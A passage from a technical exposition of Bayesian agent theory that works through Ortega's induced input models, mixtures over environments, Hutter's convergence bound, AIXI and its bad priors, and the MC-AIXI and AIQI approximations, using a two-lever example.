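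*The free energy requirements of biological organisms; implications for evolution* contains a similar idea about living things. In this 2016 paper, an organism's physical processes have a distribution of inputs built into them, and the organism wastes work if its environment generates inputs with a different distribution.

The argument gives the input model a physical meaning only under particular assumptions. The tape is not one of the symbols that the agent and environment exchange, and Ortega's theory is supposed to describe a system by those symbols alone. The code may also differ from the model the agent plans with. If both lever agents stored each observation as one bit, their tapes would grow at the same rate, and an observer would learn about their storage format rather than their expectations.

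The difference disappears under another way of accounting for energy. Thompson, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Energetic advantages for quantum agents in online execution of complex strategies*, calculate the least work that an agent needs to carry out a given strategy. A strategy in their sense specifies outputs for every sequence of inputs, but not how likely the inputs are. They treat the inputs as independent draws from a fixed distribution and require the agent to leave the physical record of each input unchanged. The most efficient classical agent remembers only those differences between past histories that affect its future responses, so an agent that always pulls L needs no memory. By their formula, it must do at least kT ln 2 of work per turn, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature, to overwrite a random bit with a fixed one. This minimum is the same for the win-seeker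 and the loss-seeker. Whether an agent's expectations affect the work it needs thus depends largely on whether it has to keep its own record of everything it observes, as Ortega's model requires.

Low energy use isn't a reliable sign of accurate expectations either. In *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025) study how much work an agent can extract from its environment. Earlier research showed that an agent processing a ready-made tape of symbols must predict them well to be as efficient as possible. Fiderer and colleagues find that when an agent's actions influence its later observations, predictive agents are generally inefficient, and the best agents have to balance prediction against forgetting.

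The input model is therefore behavioural in Ortega's technical sense. But it is behaviour in the ordinary sense, something others can observe, only if they can inspect the agent's tape and know that the agent codes its observations with the same probabilities it uses for planning.

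## Mixtures over environments and the predictor they produce

A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face can replace the single fixed input model with a Bayesian one, which consists of a prior P(θ) and a complete input model P(oₜ | θ, h, aₜ) for each value of θ. Ortega restricts θ to finitely many values.

The definition assumes that θ has a fixed value, set before the first turn and unknown to the agent. Each component is the output model of one possible environment. Components can be arbitrarily complicated, since they need not be stationary or depend only on the recent past. The definition contains no action probabilities, because the agent is uncertain only about its environment, and its policy is fixed in advance. Ortega thinks most real situations don't meet this last assumption.

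### From the mixture to the next prediction

Suppose the agent has seen the history h and has just taken the action aₜ. Its probability for the next observation is an average over the components:

P(oₜ | h, aₜ) = Σ P(θ | h, aₜ) P(oₜ | θ, h, aₜ),

summed over θ. The first factor is the component's current weight. By Bayes' rule, this weight is proportional to the prior times the probability that the component gave to the observations so far:

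P(θ) × P(o₁ | θ, a₁) × P(o₂ | θ, a₁o₁a₂) × … × P(oₜ₋₁ | θ, a₁o₁…aₜ₋₁).

The latest action, aₜ, appears nowhere in this product. The last factor concerns oₜ₋₁, which the agent received before it chose aₜ. The weight P(θ | h, aₜ) is therefore just P(θ | h), and the average becomes

P(oₜ | h, aₜ) = Σ P(θ | h) P(oₜ | θ, h, aₜ).

This is the induced input model. The latest action affects the prediction only through the second factor, where it determines which prediction from each component goes into the average.

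Earlier actions contribute no factors of their own either, because the policy gives an action the same probability whatever θ is. Including that probability would multiply every weight by the same factor, which disappears when the weights are rescaled. This cancellation fails if the choice of action depends on θ. For example, if someone who knew the world were pulling the levers to win, a pull of L would be good evidence for world 1. The cancellation also fails when the components contain policies as well as predictions. For such mixtures, Ortega stipulates in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* that an action by itself leaves the weights unchanged.

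When the observation oₜ arrives, the agent updates each weight:

P(θ | h aₜ oₜ) = P(θ | h) × P(oₜ | θ, h, aₜ) / P(oₜ | h, aₜ).

The denominator is the mixture's prediction, so a component gains weight when it gave the observation a higher probability than the mixture did and loses weight when it gave a lower one. The agent needs to keep only one running number per component. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) points out that the work per turn is then proportional to the number of components.

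For the levers, suppose the agent pulls L first and loses. A loss with L has probability 1/4 in world 1 and 3/4 in world 2, so the weight of world 1 falls from 1/2 to

(1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 3/4) = 1/4.

The predicted chance of a win is now 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8 for L, and 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 3/4 = 5/8 for R. The table continues the history for two more pulls.

| History | Weight of world 1 | Predicted chance that L wins | Predicted chance that R wins |
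|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| L, 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 |
| L, 0, R, 1 | 1/10 | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| L, 0, R, 1, R, 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 |

The loss with R exactly cancels the effect of the win with R on the weights. In general, after m observations that favour world 1 (wins with L or losses with R) and n that favour world 2, the weight of world 1 is 1/(1 + 3ⁿ⁻ᵐ), regardless of the order of the observations.

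The prediction for R rose to 5/8 before the agent had ever pulled R. Each of the two worlds in the mixture has one good lever and one bad lever, so a loss with L is evidence that R is good. A designer who thought the levers were unrelated would use four worlds, one for each combination of good and bad levers. With equal weights on those four, a loss with L would leave the prediction for R at 1/2.

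### Two coins, then every coin

Ortega's own example has no actions. A coin lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4, and the two biases have equal prior weight. If the first t tosses include h heads, a bias of 1/4 gives that sequence the probability (1/4)^h × (3/4)^(t−h), and a bias of 3/4 gives it (3/4)^h × (1/4)^(t−h). After cancelling common factors, the posterior weights are

P(bias 1/4 | h heads in t tosses) = 1 / (1 + 3^(2h−t)),

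P(bias 3/4 | h heads in t tosses) = 1 / (1 + 3^(t−2h)).

(The thesis swaps these two formulas by mistake, which would make every head count as evidence for the coin that seldom lands heads.) The exponent 2h − t is the number of heads minus the number of tails. The formula has the same form as the lever formula, with a head in place of an observation that favours world 1.

After three heads in a row, the weights are 1/28 and 27/28, and the mixture gives another head the probability 1/4 × 1/28 + 3/4 × 27/28 = 41/56, or about 0.73. Further heads bring this probability closer to 3/4 but never past it, because an average can't exceed the largest value being averaged.

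The same calculation yields the rule of succession when the prior is uniform over all biases. The sums become integrals, and the probability of another head is

∫ θ^(h+1) (1 − θ)^(t−h) dθ / ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^(t−h) dθ,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. The lower integral equals h! (t − h)! / (t + 1)! and the upper one equals (h + 1)! (t − h)! / (t + 2)!. Dividing leaves (h + 1)/(t + 2). After three heads the rule gives 4/5, which the two-coin mixture could never reach.

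### A mixture is itself an environment model

Veness and colleagues define an environment model by the probabilities it gives to strings of observations, given strings of actions. (Their observations include rewards.) The model must be chronological: adding up the probabilities of all possible last observations must give back the probability of the shorter string, whatever the last action was. They then prove that a mixture of environment models is an environment model. The proof only requires changing the order of two sums:

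Σₒ Σ_θ P(θ) P(o₁…oₜ ‖ θ, a₁…aₜ) = Σ_θ P(θ) Σₒ P(o₁…oₜ ‖ θ, a₁…aₜ) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(o₁…oₜ₋₁ ‖ θ, a₁…aₜ₋₁),

where the sum over o runs over the possible values of oₜ. The last expression is the mixture's probability for the shorter string, and aₜ has dropped out of it.

This small result is useful because a planner can use a mixture like any other environment model. Veness and colleagues' search algorithm accepts any environment model, so it works on a mixture without changes. Ortega likewise treats the induced model as if it described a real environment, and looks for the policy with the highest expected utility in it.

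Narrower classes of model are usually not closed in this way. In each lever world, the chance of a win depends only on the current pull, but the mixture's predictions also depend on every earlier pull. Hutter makes the same point about independent experiments in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*. The trials are independent under each component but not under the mixture, because learning from earlier trials means letting them change the predictions for later ones.

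The induced model need not look like a mixture. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. After h red balls in t draws, the urn holds h + 1 red balls out of t + 2, so the chance that the next ball is red is (h + 1)/(t + 2), which is the rule of succession. The urn has no hidden bias, but a mixture over hidden biases gives the correct probability for each draw. Different mixtures can also induce the same predictor, so the step from belief model to behavioural model loses information.

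The step is also undefined after any history to which every component assigns probability zero, because the posterior weights are then 0/0. For example, a mixture of "always heads" and "always tails" gives no prediction after one head and one tail. Veness and colleagues define predictions only after strings of positive probability. Except after such zero-probability histories, a mixture over environments determines a single input model.

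### Why the predictions converge

Suppose the probabilities of one component, θ*, equal the true environment's probabilities Q after every history and action, but the agent doesn't know which component this is. Ortega presents a theorem that limits how wrong the induced model can be over the whole interaction, and he credits the proof to Hutter.

The proof depends on dominance. The mixture's probability for a string of observations is a sum of non-negative terms, one for each component, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

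P(o₁…o_T ‖ a₁…a_T) ≥ P(θ) × P(o₁…o_T ‖ θ, a₁…a_T).

In the lever example, the mixture assigns every string of wins and losses, however long, at least half the probability that either world assigns it.

The theorem concerns two measures of error. Fix a string of actions, and let E stand for the average over observations drawn from the true environment. Then

S = Σₜ E Σₒ [Q(o | h, aₜ) − P(o | h, aₜ)]²

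is the total expected squared error of the predictions, and

D = E ln [Q(o₁…o_T ‖ a₁…a_T) / P(o₁…o_T ‖ a₁…a_T)]

is the relative entropy between the true probabilities of whole strings and the mixture's, in natural logarithms. The theorem is that

0 ≤ S ≤ D ≤ ln [1 / P(θ*)].

The first step compares the two measures on a single turn. For any two distributions over a finite set, the sum of squared differences between their probabilities is at most the relative entropy. For example, on the first pull in world 1, the true probability of winning with L is 3/4 and the mixture's is 1/2. The squared differences sum to 0.125, and the relative entropy is about 0.131.

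We then average this inequality over the histories that the environment can produce and add up the turns. The left side becomes S. The right side is a sum of logarithms of one-turn ratios, which equals the logarithm of their product. By the chain rule, this product is the ratio of the two probabilities for the whole string, so the right side becomes D.

By dominance, the mixture's probability for a string is at least P(θ*) times the true probability, so the ratio inside the logarithm is at most 1/P(θ*). Its average logarithm is therefore at most ln [1/P(θ*)].

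The bound does not depend on the number of turns, T, so the total expected squared error stays finite even if the agent interacts forever. The errors must therefore shrink towards zero, and Ortega concludes that the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability one.

In the lever example, the bound is ln 2, or about 0.69. The expected squared errors on the first four pulls are 0.125, 0.094, 0.075 and 0.060. The total over an infinite interaction is about 0.65, which is close to the bound. These figures are the same in both worlds and for every choice of levers, because each pull is equally informative.

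Ortega states the bound for a fixed string of actions, but it also holds for an agent that chooses its actions in response to what it sees. The agent's policy multiplies the true probability and the mixture's probability of each string by the same factor for the actions, which cancels in their ratio. The rest of the proof still holds, with the average taken under the generative measure G.

A finite total also limits the number of bad predictions. Hutter notes that if the expected squared errors in some predicted probability sum to c, the expected number of turns on which that prediction is off by more than ε is at most c/ε². For the levers, the errors for wins and losses are equal in size, so the expected squared errors for wins alone sum to at most half of ln 2. The agent should therefore misjudge the chance of a win by more than 0.1 on at most 35 turns on average.

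An average leaves open the possibility of an occasional very bad run. *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a bound for the run that actually occurs. If one adds up the relative entropy of each turn's prediction along that run, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total is at most

e × ln(6/δ) × [ln(2/δ) + ln(1/P(θ*))].

A cruder alternative uses the fact that a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its average with probability at most δ. For the levers with δ = 1/1000, this argument limits the total to 693, while the paper's bound limits it to 196. With δ = 1/100, the cruder argument gives the lower limit, 69 against 104. The paper's bound grows with the square of ln(1/δ), and a class with only two components shows that this growth is unavoidable.

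### What a prior weight costs

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the prior weight, it grows slowly as hypotheses are added. With a thousand equally weighted components, one of which is true, the total expected squared error is at most ln 1000, or about 6.9. With a million, it is at most about 13.8.

Predicting with only the component that has the largest product of prior and likelihood takes less computation than averaging over all components. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* compares the two methods on coin tosses. Both converge with probability one, but predicting with a single component can converge exponentially more slowly.

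Hutter also argues for averaging on the ground that no other predictor can have a smaller squared error than the mixture in one component environment without having a larger one in another. On the first pull of L, the mixture predicts 1/2, halfway between the true values 3/4 and 1/4, and any other prediction is farther from one of them. Hutter acknowledges that this property is weak, since a mixture with any positive weights has it. The property also holds when error is measured by relative entropy, but not when it is measured by absolute difference.

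### Where the guarantee stops

The theorem is about predictions, and the posterior need not settle on the true value of θ. If two components give the same probability to everything the agent sees, the ratio of their weights never changes. Suppose a designer adds a third lever world, in which L wins with probability 3/4, as in world 1, and R always wins. An agent that only pulls L will never distinguish this world from world 1, but its predictions for L will still converge. Ortega says that convergence of the posterior requires further assumptions, such as independent observations.

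The true component's weight is unlikely to fall far below its prior. An inequality in the proof from *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* implies that the probability of the weight ever falling to δ times its prior is at most δ. If world 1 is the true environment, the probability that its weight ever falls to 1/200 or below is at most 1/100, even over an endless interaction.

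The theorem also guarantees accurate predictions only for the actions that the agent takes. S compares the two models' predictions after the chosen action aₜ and ignores their predictions for the other actions. In the version with four worlds, where the levers are unrelated, an agent that always pulls L will learn L's chance of winning to any desired accuracy. Its prediction for R stays at 1/2, although the true figure is 1/4 or 3/4. The theorem still holds for this agent, because it never pulls R and so the error in that prediction never counts towards S.

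A third limit concerns infinite classes. The rule of succession has no constant of dominance, because a uniform density over biases gives each single bias a prior weight of zero. If the coin always lands heads, its true probability of T heads in a row is 1, while the rule gives

1/2 × 2/3 × … × T/(T + 1) = 1/(T + 1),

which is eventually smaller than any fixed fraction. Ortega mentions right after the theorem that the rule converges to any bias. It does, but this follows from the law of large numbers, since (h + 1)/(t + 2) approaches the long-run frequency of heads. His theorem is stated for finitely many components and doesn't cover it.

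The total error of such mixtures can grow without limit, though slowly. For a fair coin, the rule's total expected squared error is about 1.5 after 100 tosses and 3.7 after 10,000. Hutter shows that under certain smoothness conditions the relative entropy grows like half the logarithm of the number of tosses for each continuous parameter. This is because n tosses determine a bias only to within about 1/√n. Stating the bias that precisely takes about ½ log₂ n binary digits, and each further digit adds to the bound. If the designer instead gives positive weight to every rational bias, the bound is finite again for coins with a rational bias.

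The most serious condition is that the class must contain the true distribution, or the mixture must dominate it in some other way. A mixture can dominate a distribution outside the class. Suppose a lottery picks world 1 with probability 9/10 and world 2 with probability 1/10. The resulting distribution of observations differs from that of either world, but by Hutter's calculation the equal-weight mixture of the two gives every string at least 5/9 of its true probability, so the total error is at most ln(9/5), or about 0.59.

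For an arbitrary environment, Veness and colleagues prove the more general bound

S ≤ min over θ of { ln [1/P(θ)] + D(Q ‖ component θ) },

where the last term is the relative entropy between the truth and that component over the whole string. If some component stays within a fixed distance of the truth, the total error is still finite. If the distance grows more slowly than the number of turns, the error averaged over turns still goes to zero. They also read the result backwards: if a mixture keeps predicting badly, its class contains no good model.

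When every component's distance grows in proportion to the number of turns, the guarantee is empty, and learning can make the predictions worse. For example, when the two-coin mixture predicts a fair coin, it starts by giving heads probability 1/2, which is exactly right. But its weights depend on the number of heads minus the number of tails, and for a fair coin this difference makes ever larger swings to both sides of zero. The mixture therefore becomes nearly certain of one bias, then eventually of the other, and keeps switching forever. Its predictions are close to 1/4 or 3/4 most of the time, and the expected squared error per toss rises towards 1/8, the same as if the designer had chosen one of the two biases and never updated.

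A designer can reduce this risk by widening the class, and each added hypothesis raises the error bound only slightly because the bound is logarithmic. Hutter includes every computable environment, so it is a weak assumption that the class contains the true one.

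## AIXI: planning with a universal mixture over environments

AIXI's belief model is a Bayesian input model, a mixture with one component for every environment in a very broad class. AIXI has no belief model for its own actions. It plans by using the mixture to find the actions with the highest expected reward, so its output model comes from optimisation rather than from averaging candidate policies.

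In AIXI, each observation includes a numerical reward, and the agent's utility is its total reward. In the lever example, the symbols 1 and 0 can serve as the rewards.

### The class and its weights

The environments in AIXI's class are "lower semicomputable chronological conditional semimeasures", which *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) abbreviates to LSCCCS. "Chronological" and "conditional" are used as defined earlier. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program can output, for each probability, a rising series of lower bounds that converges to it. The program need not output how close its latest bound is.

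A semimeasure's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than one. The missing probability is the chance that no further observation arrives, as when a program runs forever without printing anything more. No algorithm can filter out all such programs in advance, so they stay in the class. Leike and Hutter say the missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but that nothing depends on this interpretation.

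Both lever worlds belong to this class, as does anything else that a computer can simulate, with or without random numbers. Every environment ν in the class gets a positive weight w(ν), and the weights sum to at most one. The usual choice is

w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)),

where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν. Ten extra bits of description cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. The universal mixture, ξ, is

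ξ(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) ν(o₁…oₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ),

summed over all ν in the class. With these weights, the bound in the convergence theorem becomes K(ν) ln 2. For a computable environment with a 100-bit description, the total expected squared error is at most about 69.

Another way to construct a universal mixture is to give a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) the agent's actions and a stream of fair coin tosses as input. The probability of a string of observations is then the chance that the machine's output begins with that string. The two constructions may give different probabilities, but they differ by at most a constant factor.

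Unlike a smaller mixture, ξ always has a component that fits the history, because for any finite string of observations the class contains an environment that produces it.

### Choosing an action

Let F(h) be the highest expected reward that the agent can still collect after history h. After the last turn, F is zero. At every earlier point,

F(h) = max over a of Σₒ ξ(o | h, a) [r(o) + F(hao)],

where r(o) is the reward contained in o. The agent takes an action that attains the maximum. In the decision tree, the formula takes a maximum at each square node and an average at each round node, and Veness and colleagues call the whole operation expectimax. If the interaction never ends, later rewards need shrinking weights that have a finite sum.

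The same recursion works for any mixture over environments, including the one over the two lever worlds. For two pulls, the calculation starts with the second:

| History | Weight of world 1 | Chance that L wins | Chance that R wins | Best second pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, 1 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 | L |
| L, 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 | R |
| R, 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 5/8 | R |
| R, 0 | 3/4 | 5/8 | 3/8 | L |

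Either lever wins on the first pull with probability 1/2, and the best second pull wins with probability 5/8 whatever happens on the first. The Bayes-optimal policy therefore has an expected 1/2 + 5/8 = 9/8 wins. An agent that knew which world it was in would expect 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2 wins, which is 3/8 more.

The policy in the table is the earlier lever agent's rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. That rule is also Bayes-optimal for three pulls, but not on the fourth, because it leaves L after two wins and a loss even though the evidence still favours L. On the fourth pull, the Bayes-optimal agent wins with probability 43/64 (about 0.67), while the lever agent's probability of winning is still 5/8.

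Because every pull in this example is equally informative, the agent never has to give up reward to learn. Suppose instead that L is known to win with probability 3/5, while R either always wins or never wins, with equal prior weight on the two possibilities. For a single pull, L is better. Over two pulls, choosing L both times gives 6/5 expected wins. If the agent starts with R, it stays with R after a win and switches to L after a loss, so it expects 1/2 a win on the first pull and 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 3/5 = 4/5 on the second. The total is 13/10, so the Bayes-optimal agent tries R first.

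AIXI explores only for this kind of reason. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI gets no bonus for novelty and stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment.

### How much the weights determine

The class of environments and the weights determine ξ, so Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it as "the unique environment that satisfies" the mixture equation. They define AIXI as the optimal policy in ξ for any countable class of environments. Meulemans and colleagues reserve the name AIXI for the universal class and call the general case AIξ.

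The policy is unique except where two actions tie for the maximum. Leike and Hutter say that the choice between tied actions is irrelevant, which is true of the expected reward under ξ, but the choice can matter a good deal in the actual environment. The two levers tie on the first pull, but in world 1 an agent that starts with L averages 11/8 wins over two pulls, while one that starts with R averages 7/8.

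This belief model therefore determines one behavioural model, apart from ties. The designer never has to decide whether the agent's own actions count as evidence, because the components contain no policies that the actions could be evidence about.

AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all the environments with the weights w(ν). Genewein and colleagues add that it does not achieve the highest reward in every environment. The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition, and its value depends on how well the weights are chosen.

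### Bad priors

The weights depend on the universal machine used to measure program length. This choice hardly matters for pure prediction, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a fixed-size translation program, so changing machines changes the error bound only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show, using two kinds of prior, that no such result holds for AIXI.

The *indifference prior* applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m turns. It uses an ordinary universal machine, altered so that every program must begin with m extra bits. These bits scramble the agent's first m actions before the original machine receives them. Since all settings of the extra bits have equal weight, the agent's actions make no difference to the observations it expects. With the levers, this is like tossing a hidden coin before each pull to decide whether to swap them. Every policy then has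 the same expected reward, so all are optimal. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural, since it has no programs of m bits or fewer and must be redesigned for each lifetime.

The *dogmatic prior* is more troubling. Choose any computable policy π, and let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever deviates, ν gives it zero reward forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. Now form a new mixture,

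ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ,

where ε is a small positive number. This is also a universal mixture, because it gives every environment in the class a positive weight.

Suppose ε is 1/100 and rewards are scaled so that their total lies between 0 and 1. The new environment ν starts with a hundred times the weight of ξ. While the agent follows π, the two assign identical probabilities to everything it observes, so this ratio never changes. Deviating leads to hell with probability 100/101, so it is worth at most 1/101. As long as the agent expects more than 1/100 from following π, following it is the only optimal action.

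If π is "always pull L", the agent keeps pulling L in world 2, where L wins only a quarter of the time. It never pulls R, so it never collects the evidence that would refute its pessimistic belief about R. This prior barely worsens the agent's predictions. It lowers each environment's weight by a factor of at most 200, which raises the bound on total squared error by at most ln 200, or about 5.3.

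In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI get only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing. This particular failure disappears if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the prospect of losing later rewards then doesn't affect its actions.

These results greatly weaken the claim that AIXI's behaviour is unique. Leike and Hutter prove that, for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal mixture under which that policy is the only optimal one on the histories it can reach. A designer who can choose the mixture's weights freely can therefore produce any deterministic behaviour in an agent that still counts as AIXI.

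Two other optimality claims are also weak. The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence scores a policy by its expected reward under ξ, so AIXI has the maximum score by definition. But an AIXI built with one universal mixture can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under a measure that uses another. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but Leike and Hutter show that every policy has this property in AIXI's class of environments. For any policy and any proposed better one, the class contains an environment that, once their actions differ, gives the first policy a reward of 1 forever and the second 0 forever.

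Requiring that the chosen machine and some standard machine can simulate each other with short translation programs would not exclude all bad priors. When ε is 1/100, the dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to simulate the standard one. The translation in the other direction mainly has to describe the standard machine, π and ε, so it is short too if π is simple. Leike and Hutter also object that this requirement only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine.

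They trace the failure to a lack of exploration and suggest adding some. For one agent that does this, BayesExp, the average shortfall from the optimal value goes to zero in every environment in the class, whichever universal machine the designer uses. To do so, it must sometimes take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The standard of success is also lenient, because it compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. An agent caught in an inescapable trap can meet it, since no available action would do better.

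### Two complaints about planning

Ortega objects to this design for a different reason, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the prior. He says that maximising expected utility makes sense only if the designer settles the whole policy before the interaction starts. The lever calculation illustrates why, since the value of the first pull, 9/8, already assumes the best second pull after each possible result.

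An agent can avoid storing this plan by running the recursion again at each turn. If the final turn is fixed, it will choose the same actions, except possibly where actions tie. This saves memory but not computation, because the first run already has to consider every later decision. (In the version of AIXI that Veness and colleagues use, the agent looks a fixed number of turns ahead, so its horizon moves and a later calculation can change an earlier plan.) The complaint therefore seems to describe the calculation correctly. An agent that calculates its policy has nothing left to learn about it, but this is an objection only if the agent is supposed to be uncertain about its policy, as Ortega thinks it often should be.

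His other complaint is the cost. With two actions and two observations, a decision tree of T turns has

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4^(T−1) = (4^T − 1)/3

decision nodes. An agent that acts once a second for a minute has T = 60, which gives about 4.43 × 10³⁵ nodes. A machine that solved a billion billion of them per second would need around 14 billion years.

This count assumes that the predictions are already available, which those of ξ are not. Each prediction of ξ is a conditional probability, the ratio of two numbers that a program can approximate only from below, so the approximations give no reliable bound on the ratio. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *new intro textbook on aixi* adds that ties make comparing actions harder still, but that a good approximation of AIXI is computable in the limit. This means that a program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one,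 though there may be no way to tell when it has done so.

According to Ortega, most engineers respond by treating the optimal policy as a "gold standard" and approximating it. He objects that researchers do not agree on how to implement, justify or compare the approximations, and looks for a new theory instead.

### Approximating AIXI

Veness and colleagues' 2010 agent, MC-AIXI, was the first practical attempt to approximate AIXI. It replaces the two parts of AIXI that are uncomputable or would take too long to compute. It replaces ξ with a mixture over prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. An algorithm called context tree weighting computes this mixture exactly, in time that grows only linearly with the number of recent bits used. MC-AIXI replaces the full recursion with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures from the mixture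 and uses most of its samples on the actions that look promising.

MC-AIXI came close to optimal play in eight small problems, including tic-tac-toe and simplified poker. It needed between 2,500 and 5 million turns of experience and between 0.1 and 12.6 seconds of search per move. In a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ states, where the agent could see only part of the maze, it learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill.

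The results are better evidence about the agent's prediction than about its planning. When Veness and colleagues replaced the tree search with a simpler method, which tries each first action and then continues at random, the scores barely changed in most of the problems. They fell sharply only in Extended Tiger, from 3.97 to −0.97 per turn. The agent also explores differently from AIXI. Working out the Bayes-optimal amount of exploration required too much computation, so the agent took random actions at a rate that started high and declined over time. Its models were too limited for realistic images or sound.

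In their textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) still teach context tree weighting and Monte Carlo tree search as the way to approximate AIXI. Genewein and colleagues describe approximations that are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but say these remain impractical. The brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources to improve steadily.

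They see a more promising route in large neural networks trained to predict huge, varied datasets, which could serve as approximate universal predictors with search and planning added on top. They leave open how far today's AI agents fit this description, and acknowledge that the theory of universal agents has not been the main driver of modern AI. So approximation is a fair answer to the complaint about computation, at least in small problems. It doesn't answer the complaint about settling the policy first, because these agents still choose their actions by planning.

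### Predicting returns instead of observations

Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), uses a mixture to choose actions without planning. It has no environment model and never simulates the future. The components of its mixture are return-predictors. For each history and possible next action, a return-predictor gives probabilities for the agent's return, which is its discounted total reward over the next H turns, rounded down to one of M levels. AIQI averages their predictions using posterior weights and takes the action with the highest expected return. With a small probability τ, it picks an action at random instead.

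Evidence for such a mixture is delayed because the agent learns the return for a turn only after H rewards. Kim and Lee therefore rotate through N separate mixtures, with N at least as large as H, so that the return a mixture last predicted is known by the time that mixture is used again.

AIQI has an output model but no input model in Ortega's sense, since an expected return doesn't give the probability of the next observation. Its hypotheses are also partly about itself. In world 1, pulling L first leads to an expected 3/4 + 1/2 = 5/4 wins over two pulls if the agent chooses its second lever by tossing a coin, and to 3/2 if it pulls L again. (These figures ignore discounting.) Kim and Lee's guarantees accordingly require a "grain of truth": each mixture must contain the return-predictor that is correct for AIQI's own behaviour, which itself depends on the mixtures. [Self-AIXI, an earlier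 agent that also predicts its own actions, keeps an environment model.]

If this condition holds, then for any ε > 0 a designer can choose the settings so that AIQI's expected return eventually stays within ε of the best attainable from its current history. For ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9 per turn, the theorem allows returns over 66 turns, 1,000 levels, 104 mixtures and one random action per thousand turns. AIXI has no comparable guarantee, and an earlier theorem by Tor Lattimore and Hutter rules one out for every deterministic policy when ε is below 1/4. AIQI escapes that result because it sometimes acts randomly, but its random actions never stop and could lead it into a trap, after which it would still count as nearly optimal.

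AIXI does better than AIQI when it has to learn from another policy's behaviour. In Kim and Lee's counterexample, an environment gives a reward of 1 at the end of each episode if the agent chose action 1 throughout, 0 if it started with action 1 and then deviated, and a small amount δ if it started with any other action. The policy that produced the data seldom completed the full sequence, so its average reward after starting with action 1 was only δ/2. AIQI learns these averages and avoids action 1. An agent that knew the environment's rules would see that repeating action 1 gives the highest reward.

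Kim and Lee also compared a computable version of AIQI with MC-AIXI on rock-paper-scissors with a biased opponent, simplified poker and a small grid world. AIQI earned more reward in all three given the same running time. It had an advantage because it chooses each action without a search, and Kim and Lee had cut MC-AIXI's simulations in the grid world from 500 to 40 to keep the running time manageable. MC-AIXI can reach optimal play in these games with orders of magnitude more computation.

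## Mixtures over policies and environments, and the treatment of the agent's own actions

AIXI is uncertain about its environment but not about its policy, which it calculates by planning. Ortega wants to avoid that calculation. It is often easy to specify how an agent should behave in each possible environment, but much harder to calculate the best behaviour for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. In the lever example, the agent should pull L in world 1 and R in world 2. A designer can combine such policies in a mixture and let the agent learn which one to follow as it acts. Ortega accepts that the resulting agent does not maximise expected utility.

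The result is a Bayesian I/O model, in which θ determines both a policy, P(aₜ | θ, h), and an environment, P(oₜ | θ, h, aₜ). The policies and the prior alone form a Bayesian output model. In the lever example, θ = 1 now means world 1 and the policy "always pull L", and θ = 2 means world 2 and the policy "always pull R". Each value has prior probability 1/2. The agent never observes the true value of θ, but the policy attached to each value is the one it should follow if that value is true.

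### Two agents from one mixture

One way to derive a behavioural model is to treat actions like any other data. Before the first pull, the mixture gives L probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. Suppose the agent draws its action with these probabilities and pulls L. Only the first component gives L positive probability, so Bayes' rule raises the weight of world 1 to 1. The agent now predicts a win with probability 3/4 and will pull L on every later turn. No run of losses can change this, because Bayes' rule can't raise a weight of zero. If the agent is in world 2, it will lose three-quarters of its pulls in the long run and remain certain that it is in world 1, even though it chose L at random.

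The other way is to treat the pull as an intervention, which carries no information about θ. After the agent pulls L, the weights stay at 1/2 and the agent predicts a win with probability 1/2. A loss then lowers the weight of world 1 to 1/4, as it did in the mixture over environments alone, and the next pull is L with probability 1/4.

The same belief model therefore yields two different laws for the first turn:

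| History | Plain averaging | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| L, 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| L, 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| R, 1 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| R, 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

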